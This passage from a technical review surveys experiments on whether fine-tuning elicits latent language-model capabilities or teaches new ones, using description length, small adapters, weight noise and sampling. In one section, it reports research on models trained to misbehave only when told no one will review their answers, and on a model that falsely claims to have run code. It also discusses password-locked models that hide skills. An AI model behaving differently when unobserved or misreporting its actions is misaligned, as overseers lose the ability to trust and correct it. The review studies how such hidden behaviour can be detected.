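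They overstate the point for short labels. They say the mutual information between a label and the correct rule can be as large as log₂ m bits even when the label has little entropy. But mutual information is the average amount that one variable reveals about another, and it can't exceed the entropy of either. A single surprising label can reveal far more than the average. For example, if only one rule in 1,024 predicts "yes" for some input, a "yes" provides 10 bits of information and identifies the rule. If the rules are equally likely, though, a "yes" occurs only once in 1,024 times, so the average stays far below one bit.

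This correction strengthens their explanation of elicitation. Ten yes-or-no labels on a given set of inputs have only 1,024 possible combinations, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 rules. If ten labels are enough to bring out a complicated skill, the starting weights and the training procedure must have narrowed the possibilities to about a thousand before the first label.

### The signatures of elicitation and teaching

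Donoway and colleagues expect total EDL to be small compared with the improvement when training elicits a skill, and large when it teaches one. As the number of training examples grows, they expect EDL per example to fall from the start in elicitation, whereas in teaching it may rise for a while before it falls.

The yes-or-no networks show why. For the network that improves after one example, EDL is 0.9 bits whether it trains on ten examples or a thousand, so EDL per example falls from 0.09 bits to 0.0009. If the steady learner stops training after 100 examples, its loss has fallen only to 0.91, and encoding a new label takes nearly as many bits as it did before training. EDL is then 4.5 bits, or 0.045 per example. After 1,000 examples, it is 0.45 bits per example, because the early examples contribute more to EDL once later ones have lowered the network's final loss.

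The other proposed signature is bits per trained parameter, which is EDL divided by the number of adjustable values that training changes. If a task requires more information than the few parameters of a LoRA update can absorb, the model does worse than it would after full fine-tuning. In the experiments, this shortfall began at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. A LoRA update with a million parameters would therefore begin to do worse than full fine-tuning at 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and at more than a million bits in teaching.

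The teaching threshold is near other estimates of what a network can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that a network can store two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, somewhat below the figure for random data in *How much can language models memorize?*. The elicitation threshold is harder to explain. If an update can store a million bits of new material, it can't have reached its capacity at 10,000. Donoway and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to the small amount of new structure to encode, but that would explain why EDL is low, not why performance suffers. They acknowledge that neither threshold has a theoretical basis yet.

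### Teaching multiplication first

*Bits That Count*, the companion study, tests these predictions on Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a collection of simple children's stories. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions, and reasoning in several steps.

In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock much of a model's best performance on a task. Across the model families and sizes, EDL per label token fell steadily with more data in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL dropped to nearly zero. Longer training or a larger data set would not have produced the high values by themselves, since shuffling changed neither and removed only the pattern.

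These results alone would make the argument circular. Nobody has a list of what Llama 3 learned in pretraining, so if the researchers classified a task as elicitation because its EDL was low, they couldn't then present the low EDL as a finding about elicitation. An intervention on arithmetic avoids this problem. The researchers first taught a model multiplication, written with the usual operator, and then measured EDL on a target task that had previously shown the teaching pattern. After this training, the task showed the elicitation pattern instead, and the information thresholds were roughly 10 to 100 times lower.

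This is the most direct experimental answer to the objection so far. Premise 1 implies that the target skill was latent both before and after the lesson, because training could produce it either way. Yet the lesson changed how much the model had to learn from the examples by a factor of ten or more. Evaluators who call the skill latent only after the lesson are using the word for a measurable difference.

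This is easy to try with arithmetic, because a researcher can name a component of the task and teach it separately. It is much less clear what the components of laboratory planning are, or whether teaching one would have a similar effect.

### Dependence on the training procedure

A different training procedure can give a different EDL for the same network and the same data. Suppose a skill is latent and one large training step would bring it out. If the researcher sets the steps so small that the loss takes 1,000 examples to fall evenly from 1 bit to 0.1, EDL is 450 bits, the same as if the network had learned the skill gradually. A high EDL may therefore reflect a poor choice of settings. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because procedures differ in how well they extract information. They recommend keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison.

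The secret parities are an extreme case. With a 30-bit secret, ordinary gradient training makes no progress, so the loss stays at 1 bit and EDL is about zero, the same as for random labels. An ideal learner that solved for the secret would take about 30 bits from the examples and then predict every new label.

The objection also applies to the procedure, because Bob already has it and Alice uses no bits to send it. Somebody could write a procedure that, after the first label, replaces all the weights with those of a network that performs the task. The loss would drop after one example, and EDL would be 0.9 bits even for an untrained network. To exclude this, the evaluator must either choose a general procedure before choosing the task or count the procedure's length, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do with their programs. Ordinary fine-tuning with standard settings satisfies the first condition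 well enough.

Donoway and colleagues deal only with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning supplies rewards instead of correct labels, so Alice has no list to send, and the formula doesn't apply as it stands. This is a serious gap, because some skills seem easier to bring out with reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted 13 numbers in a version of Qwen2.5 with eight billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 76% to 91%, while supervised training that also adjusted 13 numbers reached 83%. An evaluator who measured only supervised training could overestimate how hard a skill is to bring out.

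### Formats, shortcuts and noise

A network may have to learn the format of its answers as well as their content. Suppose that every answer in the random-label example must begin with an unfamiliar phrase. Encoding the phrase takes 20 bits the first time, 18 the second, and so on down to zero from the eleventh example onward. This adds up to 110 bits, all of which count toward EDL because the finished network predicts the phrase perfectly. In a sense the network has absorbed 110 bits of generalizable information, but it still answers the questions no better than chance. Format learning can also hide the rise in EDL per example that marks teaching, because EDL per example falls once the network has learned the format and before it has learned much of the skill. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

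A shortcut causes similar trouble and is harder to remove. If the correct option on a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a model might learn from a handful of examples to pick the longest option. Its score would jump and its EDL would be low, but the examples would have elicited the skill of comparing lengths. EDL measures how much better the network predicts, so two networks with the same EDL may reach their answers in entirely different ways.

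EDL also depends on the mix of test questions. A rule that saves one bit per label but applies to only 1% of the questions improves the average by 0.01 bits. If an evaluator tests a dangerous skill by adding a few questions about it to a broad examination, the skill will barely affect EDL, so it needs a separate test.

Small values of EDL are also hard to measure. In the example with an EDL of 0.9 bits, about 1.3% of the labels differ from the finished network's prediction, and each of those takes more than six bits to encode. Their number varies by chance from one set of 1,000 examples to another, so the total for the first pass varies by about 22 bits either way. An evaluator therefore can't distinguish an EDL of 0.9 bits from one of 20 with a single training run, but can easily rule out 450, which is enough for most purposes. Donoway and colleagues advise reporting the uncertainty, especially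 for small data sets.

### Two kinds or one scale?

The experiments found thresholds about a hundred times apart, and Donoway and colleagues think this suggests a fundamental distinction. Their own simplest model of teaching suggests something more gradual. In this model a task consists of K separate things to know, such as the capitals of K countries. Each example is about one of them, chosen at random, and after a single example the network knows that one for good, which lowers its loss on later questions about it by Δ bits. The expected EDL after n examples is then approximately

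Δ · [K − (K + n) · e^(−n/K)].

With 1,000 things to know, each worth one bit, this comes to 0.05 bits per example after 100 examples. It peaks at 0.30 at about 1,790 examples and falls to 0.10 by 10,000. When K is reasonably large, the peak is near 1.79 times K. With only five things to know, the peak comes within the first ten examples, and anyone who starts with a slightly larger data set will see only a decline. That decline is the signature of elicitation, but the same formula produces the signature of teaching when K is larger, and no value of K marks a boundary between the two.

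The model also shows that the two signatures can disagree. Suppose the network already knows 990 of the 1,000 things. The calculated curve still peaks near 1,790 examples, because the missing ten turn up as rarely as before, but it is a hundred times lower. Its shape indicates teaching, while the total of only about ten bits indicates that the network had little left to learn. Both are right, because the network had nearly all of the skill and has to be taught the rest. *Bits That Count* allows for such mixtures by using the term "predominant" learning mechanism.

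For a whole skill, elicitation and teaching look like two ends of a scale. The hundredfold gap would count against this if a broad sample of tasks fell into two groups with few in between, but tasks chosen as clear examples of elicitation and teaching would show a gap even if there were a continuous scale. Researchers could help settle this by stopping the lesson in the multiplication experiment at various points and checking whether the target task moves gradually from one pattern to the other or changes all at once.

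An evaluator who fine-tunes on a few thousand examples and finds that EDL per example is falling may have started past the peak. To detect the rise before it, the evaluator has to start measuring with very small data sets, where format learning and chance affect the result most.

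## How small a change is enough, and how easily is it found?

Besides counting what a network learns from examples, an evaluator can measure how much of the network has to change before a skill appears, and how hard it is to find a change that works. A small change can be hard to find. For example, a long random password that unlocks a model is a tiny change to its input but very hard to guess.

### A handful of numbers

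*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper whose first author is also Donoway, describes fine-tuning runs that trained only randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The pattern held across several kinds of task and several model families and sizes.

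Because the weights were chosen at random, the choice holds no information about the task, unlike the mask that Ramanujan and colleagues trained. Whatever training added must therefore be in the new values. A hundred values at 16 bits each come to 1,600 bits. Unless the task is simple enough to be described in that many bits, most of what the model needed for the first half of the improvement was already in the model.

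Morris and colleagues, whose 13 numbers made a model better at school mathematics, did not pick 13 individual weights. They replaced each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard factorization of W that identifies the directions in which W acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many weight matrices can share the same numbers. Nearly every weight changes, but 13 numbers, or 208 bits, can determine all the changes. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trained.

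Their best-known result, the rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, is less secure. Elsewhere in the paper the same model starts at 88.2%, a figure from earlier work, and training 13 numbers raises it to 91.8%. The starting scores probably differ because the prompts or answer checking differed. If so, part of the 15-point gain came from overcoming an unfavourable format. Larger models needed smaller updates, and Qwen models needed fewer numbers than Llama models at every size, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. We would expect both findings if pretraining had supplied the skill.

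An objector can get the count down to one by swapping in the weights W* of a network that already performs the task, with the swap written as

W′ = W + v·(W* − W).

Setting the single number v to 1 replaces every weight. So a count of trained numbers is informative only if researchers fix the directions of change without looking at the task, as both groups did.

The count also depends on the kind of training. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model imitate every token of a worked solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it relevant to the task.

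### Training part of an adapter

If a small update has room for what a model needs to elicit a behaviour but not for what it needs to learn a new one, a limit on the trained weights should separate the two. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this. They attached a LoRA update to a model, picked a random fraction p of its values, and trained only those on a few hundred examples of some behaviour. A second language model then scored the answers to new prompts from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The measure is a ratio:

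R(p) = (score with a fraction p trained) / (score with the whole update trained).

An automated search by other researchers gave independent evidence about which behaviours were hidden in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The search found prompts that lead the model to claim it ran code when it had not, but in roughly a million attempts for each behaviour, it found none that make the model lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Before fine-tuning, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 for each of the three behaviours on the test prompts. With 5% of the update trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two. Lashing out first appeared at 10% and recommending drugs at 15%.

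When the whole update is trained, R is 1 for every behaviour by definition, so the ratio can't show that the gap closed. But Kane and colleagues report that the model learned all three behaviours under full fine-tuning, and that full fine-tuning therefore did not separate them.

Premise 1 of the objection counts a skill as latent if some adaptation produces it. With no limit on the update, all three of these behaviours pass that test, so it doesn't distinguish between them and the objection holds. With a limit of 5%, only one passes, although the model can learn all three, so the objection fails at that limit.

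No single limit on the percentage of values trained, whether 5% or another figure, works everywhere. With too few trained values the model learns nothing, and the most revealing range varied from 3–10% for most of the behaviours in one experiment to 10–50% for another. An evaluator can still compare behaviours without choosing a percentage, by raising the limit gradually and recording the order in which they appear.

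That order can reveal what someone trained into a model. Kane and colleagues made five models that each misbehaved in one way, such as flattering the user's bad reasoning, but only if the prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights on examples that never mentioned review did distinguish them. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on each of the five sets of examples, four of the models recovered most of their own behaviour and little of the others'. The exception was a model trained to leave tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five picked up easily.

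These experiments, however, tested tendencies rather than skills. Gemma3-27b-it, a model known for expressing distress over repeated failure, recovered 0.89 of that behaviour with 5% of the update trained. (It scored 15 before any training and 39 after full fine-tuning, so the ratio overstates the effect of the small update.) It recovered 0.00 of two control behaviours, one of which was answering English questions in Greek. Gemma can already write Greek when asked and only had to learn to do so unasked, so a zero on this test is not evidence that it lacks a skill. The two control behaviours for Qwen were abusing users and recommending drugs. Its developers presumably trained it not to do either, and the small update may have failed because it had to overcome that training.

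Nobody has run the same comparison on a password-locked model and a model that never learned the skill. Kane and colleagues also don't report rates of false alarms or misses, and their method needs examples of whatever the evaluator is looking for.

### Guessing new weights

A small change is of little use to someone who can't find it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measure the difficulty of the search by doing without training altogether. They add random noise to all the weights and see how often the model gets better. If θ stands for the weights and s for the score on a task, the solution density at margin m is

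δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

where the noise ε comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005. A density of 0.1 at a margin of five points means that one random change in ten improves the score by at least five points.

For an untrained network, the density is practically zero. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights. They estimate that weights drawn from its starting distribution would behave almost exactly like the trained model about once in 10^360,000,000 draws. The chance of drawing some competent language model is higher, because their method tends to underestimate such chances and many other settings of the weights would also work, but it is still far too small for guessing to succeed. Gan and Isola tried guessing from untrained weights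 in networks of several sizes, and the scores stayed near zero.

Around large pretrained models, good changes are common. Density rose steadily across Qwen2.5 models from half a billion to 32 billion weights, and on some tasks most random changes helped. Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They draw up to 5,000 random changes, test each on a small set of problems, keep the best 50, and let the 50 altered models vote on every new question. The method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of computation for training. (Fifty votes per question did give it an advantage over models that answered once.)

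This is informative because the procedure adds so little information about the task to the model. The noise has nothing to do with mathematics, and specifying 50 changes out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits, which can't contain a method for solving word problems. The same procedure achieves almost nothing on an untrained network.

A smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests how pretraining affects density. They used a simple network for continuing curves such as waves, straight lines and sawtooth patterns, and tested it on a straight line after each of a thousand random changes to its weights. Without pretraining, the changes hardly affected the output. After pretraining on all the curves, different changes gave different plausible continuations, some very close to the line. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was nearly perfect and no change could improve it. Density is therefore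 low both when a skill is missing and when the network already shows it, so an evaluator needs the starting score to tell the two cases apart.

An improved score may also involve very little skill. Gan and Isola sorted the gains of a three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K by cause. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had solved the problem but written the answer in a form the checker rejected. On another 12.3%, its answer had been wrong and the voting models got it right. Some of the improvement is also luck. Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on GSM8K with 18 models, making 300 random changes to each and keeping the best 20. In six of the models, none of the 20 changes helped on fresh questions, and on average only a fifth did.

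### The same gains from frozen weights

Gan and Isola attribute their results to the many experts at particular tasks that they believe lie close to the pretrained weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained the same gains without changing the weights. They gave every token in the vocabulary a random bonus or penalty, which they added to the token's score before the model chose each next token. They tested many sets of these adjustments, keeping each set the same for all questions, and took a vote among the best 50.

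On MATH-500, a test of competition mathematics, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while noise in the weights with the same number of guesses raised it to 74.7%. When the researchers followed the original procedure more closely, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 pairs of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six. The researchers also calculated the approximate shift that weight noise should cause in the internal scores, and that shift alone reproduced about 90% of the changes in the model's choice of next token. On this account, noise in the weights helps mainly because it makes the outputs vary.

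Plain sampling did nearly as well for a strong model. Without noise or selection, the most common of 50 sampled answers was right on 77.7% of the MATH-500 problems. Voting can succeed only where the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, so the model was already fairly close to solving those problems. Selection mattered more for weak models, whose samples were too unreliable for a vote.

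Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to seven billion weights. Their result weakens density as a measure of how close a skill lies in the space of weights, since almost any disturbance that varies the outputs seems to work. But it strengthens the case for latency, because a fixed preference for some tokens over others can't solve an equation. If a frozen model solves more problems when its outputs are varied and put to a vote, the frozen model itself is solving them.

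### Sampling answers

If varied outputs are enough, one can skip the noise and search through the model's own answers. Researchers usually report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Any network gives every answer some probability above zero, so pass@k approaches 100% as k grows and is meaningful only for a stated k.

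Li and Liu define "accessible support" as what a model can practically produce within such budgets, and describe it as a landscape. Basins hold the behaviours that a model produces reliably. Tails hold those that rarely appear in a single attempt but turn up over many, and training that makes them common can look as if it created a skill. Other behaviours lie behind barriers, because the model would have to get through a series of unlikely steps before anything succeeds. For example, if a proof needs 20 steps and the model finds each of them one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds once in 10^20 tries. If a checker approves each step before the model goes on, about 200 attempts at individual steps are enough on average.

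The checker makes the search feasible, but it also supplies information. Picking one of ten options takes about 3.3 bits, so 20 approvals supply about 66 bits that the model alone did not have. Li and Liu classify gains of this kind as closer to creating a capability than to eliciting one, since the process that generates the answers has changed. That seems too strict when the checker is easy to run and available to everyone, such as a program that verifies proofs, because an attacker could use it too.

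### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning only makes a pretrained model's rare successes more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, training raised first-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

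Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, those on which fewer than 5% of its attempts succeeded. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the model's success. The original models also needed only 128 to 1,024 attempts, well within practical limits.

The likely cause is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. In some of these experiments, the model made eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains a success about 8% of the time, which is enough to learn from over many rounds. If it succeeds once in a million, it almost never gets a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that this happens in standard training but disputes that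 it applies to all reinforcement learning. With some outside structure, such as a planned sequence of training tasks, a model may begin to get rewards on problems that were out of reach. The paper proposes testing whether the boundary has moved by checking if the trained model can solve problems that the original model failed, giving both the same large number of attempts.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the loss of rare solutions as a fault of current methods that better training could repair. This matters to evaluators because a model can lose access to a solution in training while getting better on average. A developer who tests only the trained version may therefore miss some of what the original weights can do.

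Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, extended the range of problems the model solved. Unlike a reward alone, those solutions can contain steps that the weaker model would almost never have produced. The study left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would also extend that range. Its results therefore support a claim about the usual reinforcement learning methods on models of up to 32 billion weights, not a general limit on what models can learn from rewards.

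Both sides of this dispute assume, contrary to premise 1, that a model has a boundary at a given budget. The letter cipher lies well outside that boundary, because a model without the key would need on the order of 10^26 guesses for a sentence that uses the whole alphabet. But a locked model could look just as hopeless to someone who only samples answers, even though a little fine-tuning would often unlock it. An evaluator must therefore try several kinds of search before calling a skill absent, and even then the easiest one may not have been invented yet. For example, before Morris and colleagues devised their method, the smallest standard LoRA update to an eight-billion-weight Llama model had about three million trained numbers.

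## Does adaptation reuse what the network already computes?

Researchers can look inside the network to see what adaptation changed, instead of searching for easier ways to bring out a skill. On this reply to the objection, a skill is latent if adaptation reuses something the network already computes, and taught if adaptation builds new computation. The password-locked model's skill is then latent, because fine-tuning only has to remove the password condition. The letter cipher is at least partly taught, because its key is new to the network. In most networks, though, it is hard to tell whether adaptation reused existing computation or built something new.

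### Wrappers

The early evidence came from small networks whose workings the researchers knew. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* used transformers with simple programs compiled directly into their weights, and others trained on artificial grammars. One compiled network counted how often a certain letter occurred in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter, sometimes on strings in which the new letter always occurred q more times than the old one. The network could answer correctly on these strings by keeping its old counter and adding q. The researchers call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. Deleting a few weights or units, or training a little further on the original data, could remove the wrapper and restore the original behaviour.

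The wrapped counter fails on any string where the difference isn't q. So a network can reuse an old ability and still lack the skill the training was supposed to give it.

The same study defines capabilities in terms of hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. By this definition, a network has a capability if a linear formula applied to some layer's hidden state gives the right answer for every input of the relevant kind, even if the network's output is wrong.

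### Old parts and new connections

Researchers don't know in advance which parts of a large language model matter for a task, so they have to search for them. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that reproduces most of the network's behaviour on a task. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that it initially did badly on, such as sums and least common multiples. Fine-tuning changed the connections in the circuits two to three times as much as it changed the components.

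A component that stays in the circuit is evidence of reuse only if it still does its old job, since an untrained network of the same design has the same components. The changed connections make it doubtful that it does. The pretrained model's circuits also don't show that it could already do the arithmetic, because a good circuit reproduces the model's answers whether they are right or wrong. A comparison with a randomly initialized transformer is more informative. When Wang and colleagues altered some of the problems and searched for circuits again, the pretrained model's circuit for sums changed much less than the random network's. Pretraining had apparently left some stable structure for handling sums, even though the pretrained model usually got them wrong.

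In theoretical models, adaptation can reuse existing features or build new ones. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which post-training can use or distort existing features but cannot create new ones. But *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes small networks that learn a new feature during fine-tuning. The networks learned the feature perfectly with two of the training methods it compares, but late or perhaps not at all with others. Whether adaptation builds new features therefore depends on the training method as well as the network.

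### Features before and after training

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the two main kinds of post-training on the same data. They gave one copy of a pretrained model supervised fine-tuning and another copy reinforcement learning, then compared each with the original using a crosscoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild the internal activity of two models from a single list of features. For each feature it has one vector of weights per model, and the ratio

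size of trained model's vector / (size of original's vector + size of trained model's vector)

is near 0.5 if both models use the feature and near 1 if only the trained model does. Most features came out near 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning produced many above 0.8, and reinforcement learning produced few.

The number of "new" features depends partly on the crosscoder. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a crosscoder finds more features exclusive to one model if its training penalty adds the sizes of the two vectors separately. With a joint penalty, one experiment found no exclusive features. Shi and colleagues add the sizes separately, so their count of new features may be too high. The penalty is less likely to explain the contrast between the two kinds of training, because they used the same one for both.

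They also amplified a few features in the original models that were more active after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B then correctly answered 56% of a set of science questions it had previously got wrong, and they conclude that it already had the knowledge. But the model started with a score of zero on these questions, so changing it could not lower its score, and random guessing among four options would get 25% right. On OpenBookQA, another science test with four options, the same intervention corrected only 12.5% of the earlier mistakes.

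### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Another way to test for reuse is to leave the pretrained model's weights unchanged and see how much of the trained model's performance can be recovered. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this with "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning. They sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained one vector that pushes the pretrained model toward that kind of step. The pretrained model then wrote the solutions, and wherever the thinking model would have chosen a different next token, the thinking model's hidden state determined which vector to add.

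On three sets of mathematics problems, this closed about 76% of the gap between the pretrained and thinking models when the thinking model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained on another model's written solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while training on another model's solutions gives it new ones.

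Venhoff and colleagues argue that vectors added at 5–12% of the tokens hold too little information to produce correct answers by themselves, but a rough count makes that less certain. In a solution of 500 tokens, choosing 50 places to intervene and one of ten vectors at each place can convey about 400 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only about 10. A few general-purpose vectors would be a clumsy way to pass on an answer, but the thinking model does supply the timing, which is part of the skill. The 11% is even weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, they may have failed to find the right vectors.

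### One constant vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues remove this source of help by adding something that can't respond to the input at all. They began by splitting the effect of ordinary adaptation in two. If h(x) is a layer's hidden state for input x before adaptation and h′(x) is the hidden state afterward, then

h′(x) − h(x) = m + r(x),

where m is the average change over all inputs and r(x) is whatever remains for this one. The same split works inside a LoRA update. Where a weight matrix receives the numbers z(x), LoRA adds ΔW·z(x) to its output. If μ is the average of z(x), then

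ΔW·z(x) = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z(x) − μ).

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second varies.

Researchers trained LoRA updates for 17 tasks, from sorting news articles to answering medical exam questions, on 18 models with up to 27 billion weights. With only the constant term, the models kept 85% of the improvement. With only the varying term, they kept 61%, or 84% when the researchers estimated and removed the constant separately at different positions in the text. So the constant term alone is enough for most of the improvement, but much of the improvement is also possible without it.

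Gröger and colleagues also report that LoRA moves the hidden states for different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.91 to the shared direction (1 would mean identical). But a LoRA update with random weights reaches 0.84, so most of this agreement must come from what the hidden states already have in common. The experiments that remove one term are therefore much better evidence.

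The next step was to train only a constant vector b for each layer. This shift adapter replaces every hidden state h(x) with h(x) + b. Across the 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy was 0.620 without adaptation, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.746 with the shift adapter. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has 43,008 trained parameters and the LoRA update has 9.2 million.

The shift adapter adds the same vectors whatever the question, so only the frozen layers can distinguish one question from another. This is better evidence of reuse than a small number of trained values alone would be. However, some of the improvement probably comes from learning which labels to use. Two tasks that involve sorting articles by topic account for about a third of the total gain, while accuracy on the medical questions rose only from 0.508 to 0.543.

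### A checkpoint that fails the test

If every skill passed this test, the test would be no better than premise 1. Gröger and colleagues found a clear failure in OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies saved at many points in pretraining. The researchers adapted these copies to answer questions in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai, and counted a script as produced if it appeared in most of 40 new answers. The table gives the range over three runs.

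| Adaptation | Writing systems after 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full LoRA update | 40–42 | 42 |
| Constant part of the LoRA update | 0 | 37–40 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |
| Two examples in the prompt | 6–13 | 17–21 |
| Random vectors of the same size | 0 | 0 |

LoRA could produce nearly all of these writing systems at both checkpoints, so by premise 1 they were latent at both. The shift adapter's results show a large difference between the checkpoints that LoRA's scores don't. At the earlier checkpoint, the constant part of the LoRA update produced nothing, so the update worked only by treating different inputs differently. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model had not yet formed the capacity and that LoRA added what was missing. The change was gradual. In a separate series of nine checkpoints, the shift adapter's count rose from 6 to 41, with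 one small dip.

At the earlier checkpoint, two examples in the prompt produced about as many writing systems as the shift adapter, or more, without any training. The examples may have supplied characters to copy, but the frozen model evidently could do something that the adapter's constant vectors didn't bring out. Failure with a shift adapter therefore doesn't prove that the network had nothing to reuse. The scoring is lenient, because it checks the script and rejects very short or repetitive answers but doesn't check the quality of the Thai.

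### What a constant vector can store

Success with a shift adapter doesn't prove that a skill was latent either, because the adapter has room to store a new rule. Its 43,008 numbers take up 86 kilobytes at 16 bits each, and the key to a letter cipher needs only 88 bits. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a cipher that replaces the first letter of the input, and with a table that assigns an arbitrary word to each possible first letter. Pretraining could not have supplied either rule, but the shift adapter learned both. It did as well as LoRA in one experiment, while in another its average gain was 0.68 and LoRA's was 0.87.

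With larger tables, the shift adapter could hold only about 200 entries. Given 500, it got 115 right, while even the smallest LoRA update got 95% right. As text, 200 short words take up one or two kilobytes, so a constant vector can store much less in practice than its size suggests. This makes it a stricter test than its parameter count implies, but an arbitrary cipher still passes.

Another experiment separated the use of a table from its contents. The researchers trained 24 shift adapters on different tables and averaged them, which kept what the adapters had in common. They then trained a second set of vectors to hold the entries of a new table. With the average alone, the model tried to look up an entry and made one up in 98% of its answers. With the second set alone, it wrote ordinary text, and with both, it gave the right entries. One adapter can use an existing ability and add new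 content at the same time, so a shift adapter's success on a task may involve both.

Gröger and colleagues call a capacity "actualized" if a constant vector works on inputs outside the training data, and "memorized" if it works only on the training inputs. After training on 8 of the 26 first letters, the shift adapter gave the right word for 28% of new inputs that began with those letters and for 0.1% of inputs that began with the other 18. By contrast, eight examples of a style, such as answering in French, produced 59% of the full gain on new questions. Eight examples of a simple operation, such as returning the last word of the input, produced 68%.

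This definition works only if we know what counts as an item. Once the training data include all 26 letters, the shift adapter can apply the cipher to sentences it has never seen. The cipher is therefore actualized if the items are sentences but memorized if they are letters. "Memorized" is clearly the right answer, but we need to know how the cipher works to say so. The definition also now relies on generalization as well as reuse.

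### Reading the answer before adaptation

It may be possible to look for reusable computation without adapting the model. Gröger and colleagues fitted a linear formula, called a readout, to the hidden states of four unadapted models, much as in the 2023 definition of a capability. They tested six rules that each assign one of three answers to a list of invented words. For three of the rules, the readout was right 77–100% of the time on new lists, and the shift adapter 70–100%. For the other three, both were close to chance, which is one in three. One of these rules was the number of vowels modulo 3, on which a larger LoRA update reached 55% on one model, compared with 37% for the shift adapter.

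A readout can predict whether a shift adapter will work. But one of the rules it recovered uses a random table to assign an answer to each first letter, and the readout got every case right in all four models. The models clearly represented the first letter, but the readout must have learned the table from its training examples. A successful readout therefore shows that a network has the information a rule needs, not necessarily that it has the rule itself.

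### Do random features count?

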